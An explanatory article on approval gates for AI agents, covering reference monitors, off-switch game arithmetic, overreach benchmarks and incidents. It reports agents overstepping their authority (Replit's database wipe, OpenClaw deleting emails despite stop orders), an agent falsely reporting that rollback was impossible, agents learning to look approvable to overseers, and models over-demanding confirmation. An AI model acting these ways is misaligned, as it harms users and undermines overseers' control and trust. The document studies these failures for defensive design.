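# Separating decision, authorisation and execution in AI agents: approval gates and how they fail

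## What it means to separate deciding, authorising and acting

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a given goal by using tools, such as a shell, an email account or a payment service, in a loop. The model only produces text. To act, it emits a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and its arguments. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, passes the call on, runs it and returns the result. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, treats the harness as the structure that determines what a model can reach and how it may act.

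Each action an agent takes involves three functions. Decision is choosing the action, authorisation is granting permission for it, and execution is carrying it out. In the simplest agents, the harness runs whatever the model chooses, so choosing an action also authorises it. An approval gate separates these functions by holding a proposed action until an approver permits it. The approver may be a person, another model or a fixed rule. The enforcement point is the component that can stop the action from taking effect, and it can be separate from the approver. When a person clicks "deny", the command is blocked only if some piece of software then refuses to run it.

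### One request, two agents

A branch in a code repository is a named line of work. Programmers keep branches on their own machines and on a shared server, and old ones accumulate in both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the company's engineers describe a permission system for its coding agent, includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

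Suppose an agent asked to delete old branches does not separate deciding, authorising and acting. The model chooses the branches using the request, the list of branches and a guess about what "old" means, with no information about which ones colleagues still need. The harness runs the resulting shell command because it is well formed. The shell uses the user's credentials, so the server accepts the command as an ordinary deletion by someone entitled to delete. No step compares the deletion with the request, and the user, the only person who could have said "only the local ones", finds out afterwards, if at all.

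The same agent can be split by following the sequence in *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on agent permissions. The model can read the list of branches but has no credential that can delete one. Instead, it writes a proposal to delete specific branches on a specific server, recording the version of the code each branch currently points at. A fixed piece of code checks whether the branches exist and whether policy lets this agent request a deletion at all, but it can't check whether the proposal matches what the user meant. The user can, so the proposal goes to the user, who sees the exact branch names and the word "server" before anything is deleted.

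If the user agrees, an executor that holds the deletion credential takes over, but it cannot choose what to delete. Just before acting, it checks the branches again. If a colleague has added work to one of them since the user read the list, it stops and requests a new proposal. After deleting the branches, it records who approved the deletion, which branches it removed and where each one pointed, which someone would need to know to restore them.

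The user in this second design approves a list of deletions, not the goal of tidiness. UT Austin treats confusing the two as a basic error, because an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, never a goal. The record of what the agent did also matters. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive command against a live database during a code freeze, wiping the records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent then falsely reported that rollback was impossible. The freeze had existed only as repeated instructions to the model, and the agent's own account was the only record of what had happened.

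Instructing a model to seek approval leaves decision and authorisation in the same place, because the model still decides each time whether approval is necessary. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three language models a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked each to rule on 150 cases five times. Across the three, the models permitted 349 of 447 dangerous operations, or 78%. One model treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation, while the other two demanded confirmation even for legitimate deletions in the agent's own workspace. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Jing wrote the test cases and also built the rival architecture, so the exact rates deserve some caution, though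 this is less likely to explain the inconsistency between runs.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and sincerely pursues it, but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. An approval gate can compare the agent's action with the user's request and treat anything the agent added as unauthorised until the user approves it.

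An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how much an action will affect, for example because it thinks a shared resource is a test copy. In that case, a gate can show the approver who owns the target and where it is, provided the gate gets those facts from the system and not from the agent's description.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output that redirect the agent. An approver that never reads the planted text can still refuse the resulting action if it falls outside the user's request, such as posting a company's secrets to an outside address.

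The engineers use "misalignment" to mean that a model pursues a goal of its own. They wrote that they did not currently see this in practice, though they evaluate every model for it before release. A gate can stop such a model from acting, but only if the model has no other way to achieve the same effect and cannot persuade the approver to allow the action.

These four causes can overlap. Anthropic classes the branch deletion as overeagerness, but the same post attributes it to a misread instruction, which sounds much like an honest mistake. Much of a gate's appeal is that this distinction hardly matters, since the remedy in all four cases is to block the action, and nobody has to diagnose the agent first. The causes do differ in how hard they are to spot. An overeager action is hard to spot because it is, up to a point, sensible problem-solving.

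### Where the idea comes from

Accountants used this principle, usually called separation (or segregation) of duties, long before there were computers. The US Government Accountability Office sets out a modern form in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* for federal agencies. Under these standards, managers divide the work of authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it and handling the assets, so that no individual controls all its key aspects. The same person may still perform different duties in different transactions. For example, a clerk may prepare one voucher and issue the cheque for another, so long as nobody issues a cheque on a voucher they prepared.

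In computing the idea met a harder case, the user who is actively trying to get round the controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for a US Air Force that wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The study's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by any program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for a mechanism that does this:

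- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it, with no exempt path.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The requirements are stricter than they look, as Anderson showed with a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but this check was not always in force, because the operating system handled the program's input and output with the check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either. It ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and penetration exercises had succeeded against it, which showed that it could not protect itself.

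Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned this kind of thinking into general design principles. Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object. They warned about systems that save time by reusing an earlier answer, because the authority behind that answer may have changed. An agent's "always allow" button reuses an answer in this way. Separation of privilege holds that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are bank deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons. Their glossary also includes something close to an approval gate, a "prescript", which is a rule that a user must follow before gaining access and which creates an opening for human judgement.

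David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the two traditions together in 1987. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that research had favoured the military's interest in secrecy over businesses' need for data that stays correct. Their policy was based on separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", meaning that users change data only through vetted procedures. Jing's architecture has a close counterpart to these transactions. Its planner can submit an action as a typed record drawn from a closed list of operations, so the gate does not have to work out what a line of shell text would do.

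All of this applies to agents with little change. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals, and a reference monitor checks each call before it runs. Jing's gate is part of an implementation that a patient reader could get through, with 1,635 lines of code and a 17-rule policy file. But nobody can exhaustively test a large language model or a person. When either serves as approver, only the code that enforces the answer can meet Anderson's size requirement, and the answer may still be wrong. *Agenra* also acknowledges that even a correct monitor cannot enforce a rule that its authors forgot to write.

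The assumption that the two parties are independent carries over less easily to agents. Jing cites an industry analysis which points out that a human cannot approve their own request, whereas agents can do so "by routing through each other". Adding a second agent may therefore add no separation. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measure separation in *AuthorityLens*. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and for each one looked for the smallest group of participants able to bring it about. Their measure of a system's separation is the average size of that group across all achievable outcomes.

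In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with approvals switched on, the assistant could achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 only together with the user. The average number of parties needed per outcome was (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or about 1.47. With full access, the assistant could achieve all 599 outcomes alone, so the average fell to 1. Full access barely widened what the system could do, but it removed the need for the user's participation. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing. The mode's name is misleading, because the agent kept its shell and could achieve alone the same 537 outcomes as in the mode meant for building. The average is a limited measure because it gives every outcome equal weight and counts a user who approves everything without reading it as a full second participant.

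Separation does not always require a person. *L3M* (2026), a paper on a harness for agents that extend their own abilities, describes a pattern in which one agent builds a program but cannot run it, and another runs the program but cannot alter it.

### Before the act, after it, or on a signal

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three common patterns by when the approver is involved. In pre-execution approval, the agent pauses for approval before every potentially consequential action. In post-execution review, the agent acts first, and someone checks the results before the work is committed or continues. With escalation triggers, the agent runs on its own until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, then stops and waits for an answer.

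In the branch example, pre-execution approval holds every deletion until the user approves it. Post-execution review lets the agent delete the branches and then shows the user what it deleted. This is tolerable if the record allows someone to restore them, but useless for an email that has already been sent. GAO makes the same distinction between preventive and detective controls. It tells managers to consider preventive controls first, and notes that a detective control is only as good as the speed of the correction. An escalation trigger could let the agent delete local branches freely but stop it before it deletes anything on the shared server. That spares the user most of the questions, but oversight then depends on the trigger. If the trigger relies on the agent's own report of its confidence, the agent is in effect choosing when to be supervised.

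Pre-execution approval is the safest of these for a single action. Over a working day, it becomes less reliable because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, and approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention over many mostly harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its approval prompts, and built auto mode to hand most such approvals to a model.

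A person is "in the loop" if they must approve an action before it happens, and "on the loop" if they watch and may intervene. The distinction is clear in the debate on autonomous weapons, where Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At one level, a program selects targets and a human must approve before the attack. At the next, the program selects and engages targets by itself, but a human can override it and abort. Elsewhere the terms are used more loosely. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a reference page on trustworthy AI, defines "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision, which might well include a supervisor who only has a stop button.

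A more reliable test is what happens when the person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the agent doesn't act until they approve, and UT Austin insists that an operator's absence must never be treated as implied permission. A person on the loop has to step in to stop the agent, so their power to override it depends on having enough time to use it. An agent can delete a dozen branches faster than anyone can read the command. Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, in its 2026 framework for AI agents, accordingly asks for checkpoints that require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

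## Deciding whether to put an approver between the agent and the action

An approver stops some harm, but it also takes time and blocks some work that the user wanted. Game theory gives a fairly clear account of when an approver is worth using. The answer depends partly on how often the agent would go wrong if nobody stopped it, and most of the evidence on that comes from tests designed to tempt agents into going wrong.

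### What an answer is worth

The usual starting point is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which uses a small game to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. An agent is considering one action, which is worth U to a human. U is positive if she would want the action and negative if she wouldn't. She knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching it off is equivalent here to a refusal at an approval gate, since the action doesn't happen and the outcome is worth 0.

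Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the agent thinks possible. Without the human, the agent could do no better than the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits, and she permits the action exactly when U is positive, the outcome is U when she permits it and 0 when she doesn't, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least max(E[U], 0), because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, and so its average is never less than E[U] or 0.

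Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks that U could be positive or negative. If the agent expects the action to be good on balance, the advantage of waiting equals the expected loss that the human prevents by stopping the bad cases. If it expects the action to be bad on balance, the advantage equals the expected gain from the good cases that she lets through. This holds even for an agent that is nearly sure it is right, because her answer gives it information and waiting loses nothing.

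An agent that is completely sure of U has nothing to learn from a refusal. Waiting for the human's decision gains it nothing if she never errs, and leaves it worse off if she might. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) similarly found that an agent must be uncertain about a person's preferences before it has a reason not to disable its off switch. In their more realistic setting, the agent learns those preferences from her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and she sometimes chooses wrongly when two options are close.

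An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but designers can't simply make the agent as unsure as possible, because an underconfident agent is ineffective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated agents with too little and too much uncertainty, and found that the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

The game also assumes that the agent has the same goals as the human. The analysis gives an agent with other goals no reason to wait. An approval gate doesn't need this assumption, because the harness holds the tool call whatever the agent would prefer. The arithmetic still applies, but the designer uses it to decide whether the approver is worth having, and the agent doesn't have to agree.

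### What changes when the human errs

Let π(U) be the probability that the human permits an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U) × U], which can be lower than the value of acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the difference for an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the agent's best alternative. C is a correction, in which the human overrules what the agent would have done on its own best guess. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they happened at random. The first term is the gain from her corrections not being random. This gain grows with the agent's uncertainty and depends on π′(U), which measures how quickly her probability of approving rises as the action gets better. If her approvals have nothing to do with the quality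 of the action, the first term is zero and asking her can only make the outcome worse.

Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. σ² is small because the car's task is clear, and π′(U) is small because the toddler's judgement is poor. The formula depends on the normal distribution, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's best choice depends on only five statistics.

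### A worked example

Suppose an agent keeps proposing a kind of action that gains the user 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. With no gate, each proposed action is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A perfect approver stops every bad action and raises this to 9.

A more realistic approver might pass 90% of the good actions and 50% of the bad ones. The good actions then add 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 and the bad ones subtract 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5, which leaves 5.6. An approver who passes 93% of all actions, good or bad, yields 0.93 × 4 = 3.72. This is worse than the 4 from having no gate, because the approver blocks 7% of the actions at random and the average action has positive value.

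| Approver | Good actions passed | Bad actions passed | All requests approved | Value per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – | 4.00 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90% | 9.00 |
| Fallible | 90% | 50% | 86% | 5.60 |
| Indiscriminate | 93% | 93% | 93% | 3.72 |

The overall approval rate is a poor measure of an approver's quality. The perfect approver agrees to 90% of these requests and the indiscriminate one to 93%. Claude Code users' 93% acceptance rate could therefore reflect careful approval of mostly harmless requests, or hardly any checking at all.

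To state the general condition, let p be the probability that an action is good, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it isn't, and c the cost of asking. Let m be the gate's false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Compared with letting the action run, a gate pays when

(1 − p) × (1 − m) × L > p × f × G + c

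The left side is the loss the gate prevents, and the right side is the gain it forgoes plus the burden of asking. The user bears that burden on every request, including the harmless ones. In the example, the fallible approver prevents a loss of 2.5 and forgoes a gain of 0.9, so the gate is worthwhile as long as the burden of a question is less than 1.6. Even the perfect approver isn't worth consulting if that burden is more than 5.

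Sometimes the realistic alternative to a gate is a ban, and the gate is then valuable because it allows actions that would otherwise be forbidden. If the loss in the example were 100, the ungated action would be worth −1, so a sensible designer would forbid it and get 0. With the fallible approver, the same action would be worth 8.1 − 5 = 3.1.

The result depends heavily on how often the agent goes wrong. If only 1 action in 100 is bad, with the same fallible approver and the original stakes, the gate prevents a loss of 0.25 and forgoes a gain of 0.99, so it does more harm than good even if asking takes no time or effort. The gate breaks even when just under 4 actions in 100 are bad.

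The calculation probably overstates how much is lost by blocking harmless actions, because a refusal rarely loses the whole gain. The agent can propose the action again with a better explanation, or the user can do it by hand. But the calculation also treats the approver's error rates as fixed, and a tired reviewer is likely to miss more harmful actions.

### What the approver can see

Even a perfectly rational approver can be a poor one if the agent knows things that the approver doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with a user who wants an agent to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the agent knows whether the deletion code it has obtained is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. The four combinations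 are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always runs the code, the average payoff is 0.5. If it always asks, without showing which code it has, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The agent then takes a small loss when legacy code fails on version 2.0, in return for the gain on version 1.0 that the user would have blocked.

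If the user can't see the code, a gate that holds every action is worse on these numbers than one that holds only some. If the agent showed her which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, and asking every time would be worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, the best result available. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone.

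Partial improvements have less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a somewhat better-informed human, or a limited channel for messages, makes an optimal agent ask less often. The payoff doesn't fall in these cases, so asking less does no harm if the agent shares the user's goals. If the agent has different goals, asking less only reduces the user's supervision of it.

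*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can replace the proposed action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both share a reward that penalises safety violations and the effort of asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that, under this reward, some safe pair of strategies needs the least oversight, and neither party has reason to depart from it in any way that keeps the pair safe.

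Both parties then learned by trial and error in a simulated grid with patches of lava. By design, the human chose at random among moves that avoided the lava and did not know where the agent was trying to go. The agent still learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without any violations. So an approver may not need to understand the task as well as the agent does if danger is easy to recognise. In a second test, with two language models in simulated office and household tasks, the same training reduced safety violations.

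In Overman and Bayati's game, nobody can stop an agent that chooses not to ask. They ruled out forced intervention because they wanted to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily. An approval gate, by contrast, removes the agent's choice about whether to ask.

### Designs that keep planning apart from acting

Several writers proposed separating planning from action well before language models could use a shell. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would score best, but a tool displays the result for a person to use or ignore, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in most modern software. With a tool, the person both authorises and executes the action.

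The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested having the agent choose actions by predicted approval instead of by outcome. This "approval-directed" agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, which limits what the agent can achieve but also limits the damage from a badly specified goal. Christiano expects that an overseer who rates actions lazily would produce a half-hearted agent, whereas a mistaken goal might produce an agent that works against its user.

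An approval-directed agent acts on a prediction of approval and may never ask for it, so approval direction isn't an approval gate. Its behaviour also depends on what the ratings measure. Christiano imagines an agent that sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, the agent drives across, because crossing is the action most likely to be best. The ratings don't measure how bad a collapse would be. A gate that records only yes or no has the same weakness if anyone later uses its decisions to train an agent.

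In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks, in which no single agent has to do everything. Drexler's later "open agency" model assigns the stages of a large undertaking to different systems. Some systems propose competing plans, others criticise them, people choose a plan, and other systems carry out limited pieces of it. Drexler didn't claim that this makes ordinary agents harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a passage that describes the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

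Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to build an AI with no goals of its own, called Scientist AI. It would form explanations of the world and answer questions with calibrated probabilities. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent, estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. In the worked example, an action with probability q of going wrong is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 50 × q, which is positive only when q is below 1/6. The guardrail should therefore block anything riskier, though someone still has to supply the gain of 10 and the loss of 50 that set this threshold.

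### The pressure to remove the approver

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that designs like these will lose to systems that act for themselves, partly because they are slower. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, improving the algorithm cannot more than double the speed of the whole process. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the time, and the incentive to remove them grows.

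Gwern adds that the person may stop being useful as a check. People who rarely make a decision lose the skill to make it well, and eventually spoil more decisions than they correct. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, the humans once improved on the program's moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided who won. In the worked example, this would mean that m and f had changed enough for the gate to do more harm than good.

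Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more from them. This is a weaker objection to approval gates than it first appears, because many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an input to concentrate on or which examples to train on. A designer can leave those choices to the agent and still hold an email or a payment for approval.

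The argument about speed depends heavily on what share of actions wait for approval. Suppose an agent takes 5 seconds over each action and a person takes a minute to answer. If every action waits, the agent takes 65 seconds per action, 13 times as long. If one action in 50 waits, the average is 6.2 seconds, or 24% longer. A business could easily lose to faster competitors under the first arrangement but keep up under the second. Trading programs already operate somewhere between full approval and no control, since they trade without waiting for anyone but within tight limits on what they may do.

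Gwern's prediction has still held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that companies did build agents, because users wanted them and it made business sense. Anthropic's auto mode meets the same demand. A gate that is worth having for society, or for the user in the long run, may not last if each approval takes the user's time and attention while someone else gets most of the benefit.

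Another objection is that a system built only to plan may recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking such a system for the best plan that uses its controller's resources. The system is one of those resources and may be better at the job than any other, so the best plan may be to let it act. An approver can still reject that proposal, but may not notice what the plan contains. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people or present a suggestion in the most attractive light.

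### Learning to look approvable

Training can make this problem worse. If developers reward an agent whenever a person approves its work, they reward it for what the person can see. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when people see only part of what an AI system does, training on their feedback can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws. They also cite a theoretical result that an assistant may have reason to interfere with what the human observes even though they share a payoff, so the problem can arise without malice.

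A gate could lose its value this way without a manager noticing any change in its approval rate. In the worked example, the fallible approver passes half of the bad actions. If the agent learned to get 85% of them through, the gate would be worth 8.1 − 4.25 = 3.85, slightly less than no gate. The overall approval rate would rise only from 86% to 89.5%.

Christiano's main answer is to keep the overseer more capable than the agent. The agent should predict what the overseer would conclude after hours of thought, rather than what would get quick approval, and the overseer should know whatever the agent knows. Christiano also wants the agent's internal steps to be ones the overseer would approve of, so that the agent never searches for ways to exploit the overseer's mistakes. It isn't obvious how a developer could check this inside a large neural network.

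*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* suggests that a tool should keep the search for an answer separate from the choice of how to present it. At an approval gate, this means that the component that proposes an action should have no control over how the approver sees it. Developers can also avoid training an agent on its approver's decisions. This removes one incentive to please the approver, but it doesn't remove any tendency to please people that the model learned earlier from human ratings.

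### How often agents overstep when nothing stops them

All of these calculations need an estimate of how often an ungated agent does something it shouldn't. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench to measure overreach, meaning any action the user didn't authorise, whether or not it does harm. They began with 44 documented cases from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. For each, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the instruction. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks.

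The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where the forbidden actions were technically possible but there was always a legitimate way to finish the task. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked. Four models attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. They also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, so completion was not evidence of good behaviour. In one task, a user asked for this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and did not finish the task.

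Two findings are evidence against the idea that better models will make gates unnecessary. More reasoning made no reliable difference to overreach, which occurred in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures produced more overreach than planted instructions (23.5% against 17.6%), so defences that look only for attacks would miss much of the overreach.

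The agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the runs in which they did not consult the user. The gap persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but this doesn't show that asking caused the restraint. An obvious boundary in the task might prompt agents both to ask and to stay within it. The simulated user was also close to a perfect approver, because it always answered and refused every request outside the original instruction. Agents that consulted it still overstepped in some runs, presumably because they were free to choose what to ask about.

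Another comparison seems at first to support asking more strongly. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding products with six underlying models on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder in which one old file holds the only copy of some credentials. They describe one product, OpenHands, as a framework that asks before continuing. It overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, while the three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its caution had no obvious drawback.

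*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark by most of the same team, tested the same four products on new scenarios with five models, some of them different versions from before. The ranking reversed, and OpenHands now overstepped most.

| Product | Range in *Overeager Coding Agents* | Range in *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 22.6–57.2% |
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 5.4–23.2% |
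| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.8% | 6.4–25.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–16.9% | 4.8–18.4% |

The results differ partly because the two benchmarks count different things. The first counts specific forbidden actions, while SNARE also counts any file the agent adds or removes without being asked, including changes the user would have accepted. SNARE therefore probably overcounts, but the first benchmark may have missed real overreach in OpenHands. Either way, products differ in many ways besides whether they ask, and Qu and colleagues ran the first comparison with permission gates disabled. Their comparison shows that the software around a model matters a great deal, but it is poor evidence that asking made the difference.

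The wording of the request also matters, and it is easy to change. In a smaller set of 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, the first benchmark compared requests with and without an explicit statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% with one model, and by 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points with two others. The difference shrank to about 3 points in the full set of 500, where many other features also varied. A clear statement of scope may therefore reduce how much overreach a gate has to catch, but relying on it alone would be rash.

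### From test rates to ordinary use

None of these figures estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The tasks in AuthorizationBench are based on failures that somebody thought worth reporting. *Overeager Coding Agents* included a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent would fall into its trap and a scripted cautious one would avoid it. SNARE directs more of its runs towards the kinds of scenario that have already caused overreach, and adds pressure such as a claim of urgency. Qu and colleagues say that their figures show how often SNARE can elicit overreach, not how common it is.

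Deciding what counts as overreach adds more uncertainty. Two people reviewed 50 runs from *Overeager Coding Agents* and upheld 19 of the 25 that the automatic rules had flagged. Overreach also doesn't always cause loss. In AuthorizationBench, 36.6% of overreach occurred in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. A user may reasonably object to such an action, but it wouldn't count as a loss of 50 on the worked example's scale.

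The benchmarks also count tasks, whereas a gate handles individual actions. Suppose, for illustration, that one ordinary task in 20 contains a temptation like those in AuthorizationBench, and that each task takes 40 tool calls, of which at most one oversteps. If the agent oversteps in 19.2% of the tempting tasks, about 1 call in 4,000 would overstep.

If the fallible approver from the worked example reviewed every call, blocking 10% of harmless calls worth 10 each would lose about 1 per call. Because the approver catches only half of the bad calls, each bad call would have to do more than 8,000 in harm to justify the gate, even if asking took no time or effort. If the designer could identify the 1% of calls that carried nearly all the risk and ask only about those, the threshold would fall to about 80. The risk of losing a company's database might justify asking about every call, but for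 most smaller harms the gate is worth having only if most calls can go ahead without approval.

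## Putting the gate where the agent cannot skip it

An approval gate, however few actions it covers, protects the user only if the agent can't take those actions without approval. An instruction to ask first doesn't meet this condition, because the agent may lose, misread or disregard it, and its tools will still work.

### An instruction is not a gate

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. According to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails.

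Yue was away from the computer and sent messages from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer and killed its processes. The OECD incident record *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

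Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a session with a summary once the session is too long for the model to read at once. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction. The test inbox was too small to trigger it, so the agent worked well there for weeks and the problem never appeared.

Compaction may explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop, since her messages were new. Perhaps the model didn't receive them in time, or it read them and carried on. In either case, the harness kept running the commands because no software required her consent before running them. The agent later admitted violating her rule and promised not to do it again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). That promise was only text, so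 another compaction could drop it.

An instruction can also fail while it is still in the model's context. In the prompt-only test by Jing described earlier, every call included the instruction to seek approval, yet the three models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. They permitted 94.7% of the commands whose effects were disguised. Of the 2,250 calls Jing attempted, 2,249 completed and 2,164 produced an answer the software could interpret.

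These rates count a request for confirmation as permission, because Jing assumed that an agent with nobody watching would grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra, which was counted as permitting every dangerous operation, never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls. An attentive user might have stopped some of those operations. The 78.1% rate therefore applies to unattended agents and overstates how often the models ignored the instruction.

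The disagreement between repeated runs is harder to excuse, because a user who tried the instruction once and saw the agent ask for approval would have learned little about what it would do next time.

### Building the enforced version

To rebuild Yue's agent so that a forgotten instruction does no harm, a developer would first change what the agent can submit. OpenClaw wrote shell commands, and there are many ways to write the same deletion in a shell, so a program that checks the text has to recognise all of them. Jing's architecture avoids this problem because its typed records allow only a closed list of operations. For an inbox, a record might contain the operation "move to trash", the name of one account and a list of message identifiers.

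*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) goes further by converting each proposal to a standard form. Three requests to send the same email become identical, and receive the same ruling, even if one lists its fields in a different order and another adds an empty field. Typed records make the agent less flexible, since it can't do anything that its developers left off the list. They also don't stop a harmful request that is correctly filled in.

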